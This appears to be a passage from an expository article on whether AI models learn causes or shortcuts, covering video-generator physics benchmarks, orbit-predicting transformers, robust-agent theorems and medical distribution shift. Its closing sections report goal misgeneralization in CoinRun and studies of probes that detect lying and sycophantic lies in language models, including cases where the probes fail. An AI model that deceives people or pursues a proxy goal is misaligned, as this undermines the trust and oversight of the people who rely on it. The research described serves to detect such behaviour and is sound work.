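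Li and colleagues also tested pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes, such as a fast book that tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one that leaves it on the table. A generator that always tips the can would get half of the individual videos right but none of the pairs. Close to the point where the outcome changes, MiniMax-H3 got 67% to 70% of individual outcomes right, but only 19% to 23% of pairs. The best generator got 42% of pairs right. These percentages are approximate because the program that judged the outcomes agreed with people 79% of the time.

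### Plausible videos and correct formulas

Many benchmarks would miss these errors because they test only whether a video looks plausible. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for instance, gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it respects, such as the rule that objects should not float. A ball falling at a fifth of the correct rate could still earn the point for gravity. When Khanbayov and Kurban had an AI model rate their clips for plausibility, its ratings were almost unrelated to how well the motion fitted any physical law. Comparing a clip with the correct video frame by frame can be just as misleading. In Li and colleagues' tests, repeating the first frame scored better than every generator on three standard measures of this kind.

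The newest benchmarks therefore measure physical quantities. *PVBench* (2026) tracks objects in three dimensions and checks whether quantities that should be conserved stay constant. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) extends measurement to optics, fluids and magnetism with 40 controlled tasks. It tested eight generators and found a gap between how coherent their videos were over time and how well they did on explicit physical tests.

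*Apple-π* (2026) tests choosing a physical law separately from applying it. Its mechanics problems require a model to read the quantities in a picture, select the right formula and generate the motion. GPT Image 2, which combines language understanding with image generation, scored 0.82 out of 1 for the formula but 0.41 for the motion. Seedance 2.0, the best of the video generators, scored 0.48 and 0.32. The two motion scores are only roughly comparable, because GPT Image 2 produced a few still frames instead of a video. Even so, a model that can identify the right law may be unable to generate the motion that follows from it.

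### Accurate orbits without the force

Accurate predictions of motion would not settle whether a model has learned the laws behind it either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

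To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others when many answers fit the examples. Unlike an ordinary probe, it trains the network itself on small new tasks and examines how the network generalizes.

In one of their simpler tests, a marker moves along a row of five squares. From square 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers randomly label each square 0 or 1, train the network on a few sequences of moves, each paired with the label of its final square, and see how it labels other sequences. They repeat this with many random labellings.

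A network that keeps track of the squares should give the two sequences the same label every time. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares, since a network that gave every sequence the same label would meet the first requirement. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92.

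The researchers found a likely reason in the board game Othello, where the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same next moves were legal in both. Knowing the legal moves was enough to do well in training, so the networks did not need to know the whole board.

For orbits, the equivalent of the square is the set of masses, relative positions and velocities, and the transformer's generalizations followed it poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

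*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to describe the transformer's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

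The comparison model had an advantage. The transformer saw only positions, and a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so even someone who knew Newton's law could not have calculated the force on the planet from that data. The unknown mass doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the force should still have fallen with distance, and three of the five formulas did not include distance.

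In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received.

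When the network was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). As the formula for the falling ball shows, a network that has the current and previous positions needs only the acceleration to predict the next one. In this simulation, the acceleration depends only on where the planet is, because every sun has the same mass. If the suns had different masses, two positions would not be enough.

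A linear probe can't show that a network uses the force, though it is hard to see how else this network could predict the next position. The network with 100 positions predicted better, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping that accurate prediction will lead to the law. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's method here.

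Kepler's ellipse is more than a surface feature. A long enough stretch of an orbit determines the ellipse, and the ellipse accounts for what distant stretches have in common, so it comes close to being a natural latent. But if something knocks the planet off course, the old ellipse no longer predicts its path, while the force law still does.

### What would acting add to watching?

Recordings of undisturbed orbits don't show how a body moves after something pushes it. A learner that could push objects would get data on such cases, along with a record of when it had pushed.

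Acting can also separate quantities whose effects look the same in a video. Li and colleagues point out that a block sliding on a level floor slows down at a rate equal to friction times gravity. A friction of 0.2 with a gravity of 10 produces the same motion as a friction of 0.4 with a gravity of 5, so no number of videos of that slide can distinguish them. Someone who drops the block can measure gravity, then calculate the friction. Interventions help in the same way in identifiability theory.

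A model could learn this from a video of somebody else dropping the block, if its training data include one. Two studies of video generators suggest that such recordings help. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained one generator further on just 100 clips of single falling balls, which raised the average gravity in its videos from 1.81 to 6.43. Its videos of two-ball drops and of balls on slopes also improved, though the clips contained neither. Li and colleagues trained a generator on simulated videos in which they varied gravity, friction and speed, and its errors fell even for types of interaction left out of the training. In both studies the researchers chose what the videos showed, and the generator was only trained on them.

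*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, leaves open whether passively observed video is enough or a model needs to interact with the world. The main advantage of interacting may be that the model can choose experiments that are missing from its data. A person assembling a training set has to guess which ones to include.

An agent that learns by acting also needs accurate feedback. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates worlds that users can explore and change in real time. An agent could practise there, but the model produces the result of every action. If balls fall too slowly in the generated world, the agent will learn to expect that. Practice corrects such errors only in the real world or in an accurate simulator.

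A direct test could use three copies of one model. The first would choose its own pushes and drops in an accurate simulator. The second would train on recordings of the first copy's experiments, and the third would train on the same number of ordinary clips. If the first two did equally well on unfamiliar motion and the third did worse, the benefit would come from the experimental data. If the first did better than the second, acting would provide a benefit beyond the recorded data.

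## When does the difference matter on unfamiliar data?

On unfamiliar data, a surface feature can be a better guide than a cause, provided that its correlation with the label holds. In the cow and camel example, a network that follows shape classifies 90% of photographs correctly. A network that follows the background is correct whenever the background matches the animal, so it does better than the shape network if they match in more than 90% of the new photographs. If they match in 93%, switching from background to shape would raise the number of mistakes per 1,000 photographs from 70 to 100.

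The possible losses from following the background are much larger than the possible gains, though. It can be at most 10 percentage points more accurate than following shape, but where most cows stand on sand and *p* is 0.05, it is 85 points less accurate. If *p* is 0.95 in most new regions and 0.05 in the rest, following the background is better on average only when fewer than one region in 18 has a *p* of 0.05.

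Real data often meet the condition. In the 16 prediction tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, models with access to every feature always did better in new environments than models that used only likely causes. The restriction was severe, since Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes of death in hospital. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the non-causal features kept almost the same relation to the target across environments, while some supposed causes, such as place of birth in predicting income, did not. They suspect that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that there were hidden common causes.

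Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the relation between the non-causal features and the target reversed, and the causal model performed better. A simplified version shows how large the change has to be. Its target is *x* + *s* × *r* + noise, where *x*, *r* and the noise are independent and have variance 1. A model trained on both features where *s* = 1 predicts *x* + *r*, so its average squared error at other values of *s* is 1 + (1 − *s*)². A model that uses only *x* has an error of 1 + *s*², which is lower only when *s* is below 0.5. Since *r* helps to generate the target in this formula, calling it non-causal is debatable, and the simulation is better evidence about unstable features than about non-causal ones.

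### Three ways the data can change

Researchers call a change in the statistics of the data a shift. Three kinds of shift have different effects on the two rules for cows and camels. Half of the animals are cows in every row of the table except the second.

| What changes | Example | Accuracy of background | Accuracy of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 95% of cows stand on sand and 95% of camels on grass | 5% | 90% |
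| Mix of cases | 99% of the animals are camels | 95% | 90% |
| Mechanism | Breeders produce cows that are shaped like camels | 95% | 50% |

*OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes shifts in correlation from what it calls diversity shift, in which the new data have features that the training data lacked. Photographs of cows in snow are an example if the training photographs showed only grass and sand. A rule based on those two backgrounds provides no basis for classifying the new photographs.

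Changing the mix of cases leaves both accuracies unchanged in this example, but it changes how far one can trust a particular answer. Among 1,000 animals of which 10 are cows, the shape rule correctly labels 9 cows and wrongly labels 99 camels as cows, so only 8% of its "cow" labels are right. Someone who knows the new proportions can correct for this without changing the model's concepts.

In the third row, following a cause does not help because the cause no longer has the same effects. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls the medical equivalent manifestation shift, in which a disease shows itself differently in the body. It concludes that correcting for such a shift requires strong assumptions about what the differences are. It also describes annotation shift, in which the people who label the images change their policy or their definition of a disease. *LLM Embeddings Improve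 Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) similarly says that when the relation between inputs and labels changes in tabular data, the old data may reveal little about the new case.

A causal model may still be easier to repair. Someone who knows the formula for a falling ball has to change only one number, the acceleration, to use it on the Moon.

### Must a robust agent learn causes?

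If conditions keep changing in new ways, a rule that relies on one correlation will eventually fail. This suggests that a system that can cope with every such change must have learned the causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

A causal graph describes the world, with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. An agent makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. The agent's regret is the expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy. A shift is an intervention that fixes a variable at some value, or transforms its value without regard to the other variables. A shift can also be a mixture, which applies one intervention with probability *q* and another otherwise. The agent knows which shift has occurred and chooses a policy for it. The theorem states that if the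 agent's policies are optimal under all these shifts, an observer can use those policies to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the score.

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Before meeting a patient, a doctor decides whether to pack a fever drug. Packing it scores +1 if the patient has a fever and −1 otherwise, and leaving it behind scores 0. An observer knows these scores but has no information about infections or fevers.

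The observer first tells the doctor that every patient now has a certain infection, and the doctor packs the drug. Fever must therefore be more likely than not in infected patients. To find out how likely, the observer describes a mixture. With probability *q* the patient has the infection, and otherwise something has suppressed any fever. If *P* is the probability that an infected patient has a fever, packing the drug has an expected score of

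*q*(2*P* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = 2*qP* − 1.

This is positive when *q* is above 1/(2*P*). The observer tries many values of *q* and finds that the doctor starts packing the drug at 0.625, so *P* must be 0.8.

The observer then asks about patients whom a vaccine has protected from the infection. This time the doctor leaves the drug behind, so the observer mixes in cases where something else has caused a fever. The observer infers from the doctor's switching point that protected patients have a 0.1 probability of fever. Preventing the infection therefore lowers the probability of fever from 0.8 to 0.1, so the infection causes fever. The same method gives a fever rate of 0.31 when nobody has intervened. If a share *s* of patients have the infection, 0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.31, so *s* = 0.3, and the observer has recovered the whole causal model from the doctor's decisions about packing the drug.

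The general proof starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back through their causes in the same way. Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and Everitt also proved an approximate version. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links. They proved the converse as well, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose policies with low regret.

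The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score, which allows classification but rules out most robot control. It also assumes that the best decision depends on what the world is like. The result holds only for "almost all" worlds, because in a few finely balanced ones a cause has no effect on the expected score.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with a very large set of shifts, affecting every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. A network that labels cows by background can do well for years in places where *p* stays above 0.9. Its success would not imply that it had learned any causes, because it would never have faced the shifts the theorem requires. The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not show whether the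 label causes the features or the features cause the label, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, makes two objections to the theorem's interpretation. The first is that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas these agents are given a description of each change. One of the paper's authors replied, and it seems right, that handling an unknown change is strictly harder than handling a known one, so an agent that can handle unknown changes must also have learned the causal model. The second objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour. The observer chooses the variables and reconstructs a model from the agent's answers, but the agent may not use anything like that model to make its decisions. This objection still holds, and answering it for a particular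 network would require experiments on the network's internal activity.

### The extension to general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* for agents that act on the world over many steps. These agents face new goals within the same world rather than changes to the world itself.

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with an unknown probability. An observer offers it a choice of goals. It can press a red button and then see the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and see it open more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the button for the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the number 60 until the robot switches buttons, the observer can estimate how often the door opens. If the true probability is *P*, the error of such an estimate is at most

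√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))],

where *n* is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.05 when *n* is 201. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about the consequences of their actions. Agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action need not contain any, as Richens and colleagues also proved.

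In an experiment with a simulated world of 20 states, agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the observer's estimates were still fairly accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that see only part of the world or act partly at random.

These results show less about causes than the earlier theorem does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is an ambiguous term, and here it means only the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. If two things always change together at each step, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other,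 until somebody changes one of them separately.

### Hospitals and scanners

Medical images contain traces of where they come from, such as a scanner's contrast or a laboratory's method of staining tissue. These traces become shortcuts when hospitals treat different kinds of patients. Suppose 40% of patients at one hospital and 2% at another have pneumonia, and a model trains on equal numbers of X-rays from both. It could learn to recognize the first hospital's scanner and give all its images a high pneumonia score.

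A common measure of such a model is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The scanner detector has an AUROC of 0.79 on the combined data, although it doesn't detect any signs of pneumonia. At either hospital alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar real case. The researchers trained networks to detect breast cancer in patches of tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each type of network over ten training runs. The hospitals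 differed mainly in staining and imaging, so the networks that failed probably relied on how the slides looked as well as on the tumours.

According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), features from pretraining often remain useful when only the scanner or the patients change. In the tissue experiment, however, pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable. Randomly altering the training images reduced the variation in accuracy but did not eliminate it. Hospitals can also test for such failures before using a model, for example with the method in *RadEdit* (2023), which uses a diffusion model to edit medical images to imitate changes in scanners, patients and the appearance of disease.

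### Accuracy on old and new data

The tissue data are an exception in the study by Miller and colleagues, who tested more than 3,000 models. On most other data sets, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicted its accuracy on new data. Accuracy usually fell, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that a straight-line fit to accuracy on familiar data accounts for, after a standard rescaling of both.

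| Familiar data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | A newly collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 |

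This pattern can appear even if the better models had not learned causes. As long as *p* stays above 0.9, networks that more often follow the background do better on both old and new photographs. Some models are also better at recognizing everything, which raises both accuracies, so the line can rise even where *p* is lower and the models rely somewhat on shortcuts.

Other studies found exceptions where this reasoning predicts them. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, showed that old and new accuracy do not have a strong positive correlation on tests where a misleading correlation reverses. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), old and new accuracy on coloured digits rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. They rose together again if training stopped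 before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

These exceptions make it harder to estimate a model's accuracy without labelling new data. One method measures how often pairs of models agree on the new data, since agreement usually follows the same line as accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading correlations bend both lines into a moon shape, with the agreement curve above the accuracy curve. The models then agree on wrong answers, so the estimate is too high.

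### The wrong goal in CoinRun

Besides causing a classifier to give wrong labels, a shortcut can cause an agent to skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin and trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

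During training, going right and reaching the coin earned the same reward on every level, so the agent's mistakes could not have revealed the difference between the two goals. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent did not learn to pursue the coin even after training on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right. A second agent continued learning on levels where the coin was elsewhere, without receiving any reward there, and did learn to pursue it. Its method evidently made use of levels where the two goals required different behavior.

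A little variety in the coin's position can also be enough. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level, the agent could collect coins anywhere in new levels. Encouragingly, the training data did not have to include every position, but someone had to know that the coin's position needed to vary.

The theorem about general agents applies to agents that receive a goal and pursue it well, so it does not rule out this kind of failure. An agent could accurately predict the consequences of every jump and still run past the coin.

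### Do truth probes detect truth?

Researchers would like to tell from a language model's internal activity whether it is lying. They train a probe on the model's embeddings of true and false statements, or of honest and dishonest answers, then apply it to new ones. The probe may have learned to detect truth, or some other difference between the two groups in its training data.

A result in *Rift* (2026) fits both interpretations. *Rift* trained probes on a small model's honest and false answers to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject perfectly separated honest answers from lies in the other two, so it had learned more than facts about its own subject. But the answers followed the same templates in every subject, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the templates.

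Results across more varied tasks are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that probes generally failed on new tasks, with exceptions for some pairs of tasks. But in one case in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements judged answers to exam questions better than probes trained on those exam questions. Probes can also transfer better one way than the other. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on statements about medicines scored 0.82 on statements about cities, while those trained on cities scored 0.62 on medicines, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This difference would not arise if every probe found the same direction for truth equally well.

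Some probes do worse than guessing, which is more informative than a score near chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and lies in settings that invert the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on these inverted settings had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. It tended to rank false statements above true ones, so its scores were related to truth, but in the wrong direction.

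*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how this can happen. Researchers often train a probe in settings where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, so the true answer is also the required answer in every example. A probe that detects either property fits the data perfectly, just as "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. When the model is supposed to lie, the true answer and the required answer differ, and a probe that detects the required answer ranks the lie above the truth.

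The paper tested this explanation by training new probes on a mixture of truthful and deceptive settings. It also randomized the codes in which the model gave its answers, so that a probe could not succeed by learning a fixed code. In deceptive settings, the original probes had an AUROC near 0 at the last layer, while the new ones had an AUROC of 1.000. The new probes worked even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely in every case tested. The information about truth was therefore available to the original probes too, but their training data did not separate truth from the required answer.

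### Does broad training make the problem go away?

A sceptic could accept all of this but argue that the difference matters less and less in practice, because recent models train on so much data that few inputs are unfamiliar. Some evidence supports this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together did well on each type, so the model's embeddings contain a direction that works for all of them. The CoinRun agent needed coins in only a fifth of each level. In the SpuriVerse experiments, training vision-language models on artificial examples of some misleading correlations also helped them with kinds they had not trained on.

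But the probe trained on everything was tested only on types of lie that were in its training data. Its success shows that broad training works for those types, whereas a probe that monitors a model for deception may encounter a type that nobody has thought to collect. Further training can also change the model itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with chat models, which have been trained further. Probes transferred between ordinary truths and sycophantic lies much better in the base models. The later training had moved sycophantic lying towards a separate part of the embedding space. A probe that works before further training may therefore fail after it, even if the probe's own training data were very broad.

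Broad training data also helps only with the correlations it breaks. The 100,000 CoinRun levels had different obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place. The video generators that researchers tested in 2026 probably learned from a huge variety of scenes, nearly all of them filmed under the Earth's gravity. When prompted for the Moon's gravity, one of the best generators made an object fall faster than it would on Earth. That failure doesn't matter to most users, who want videos of life on Earth.
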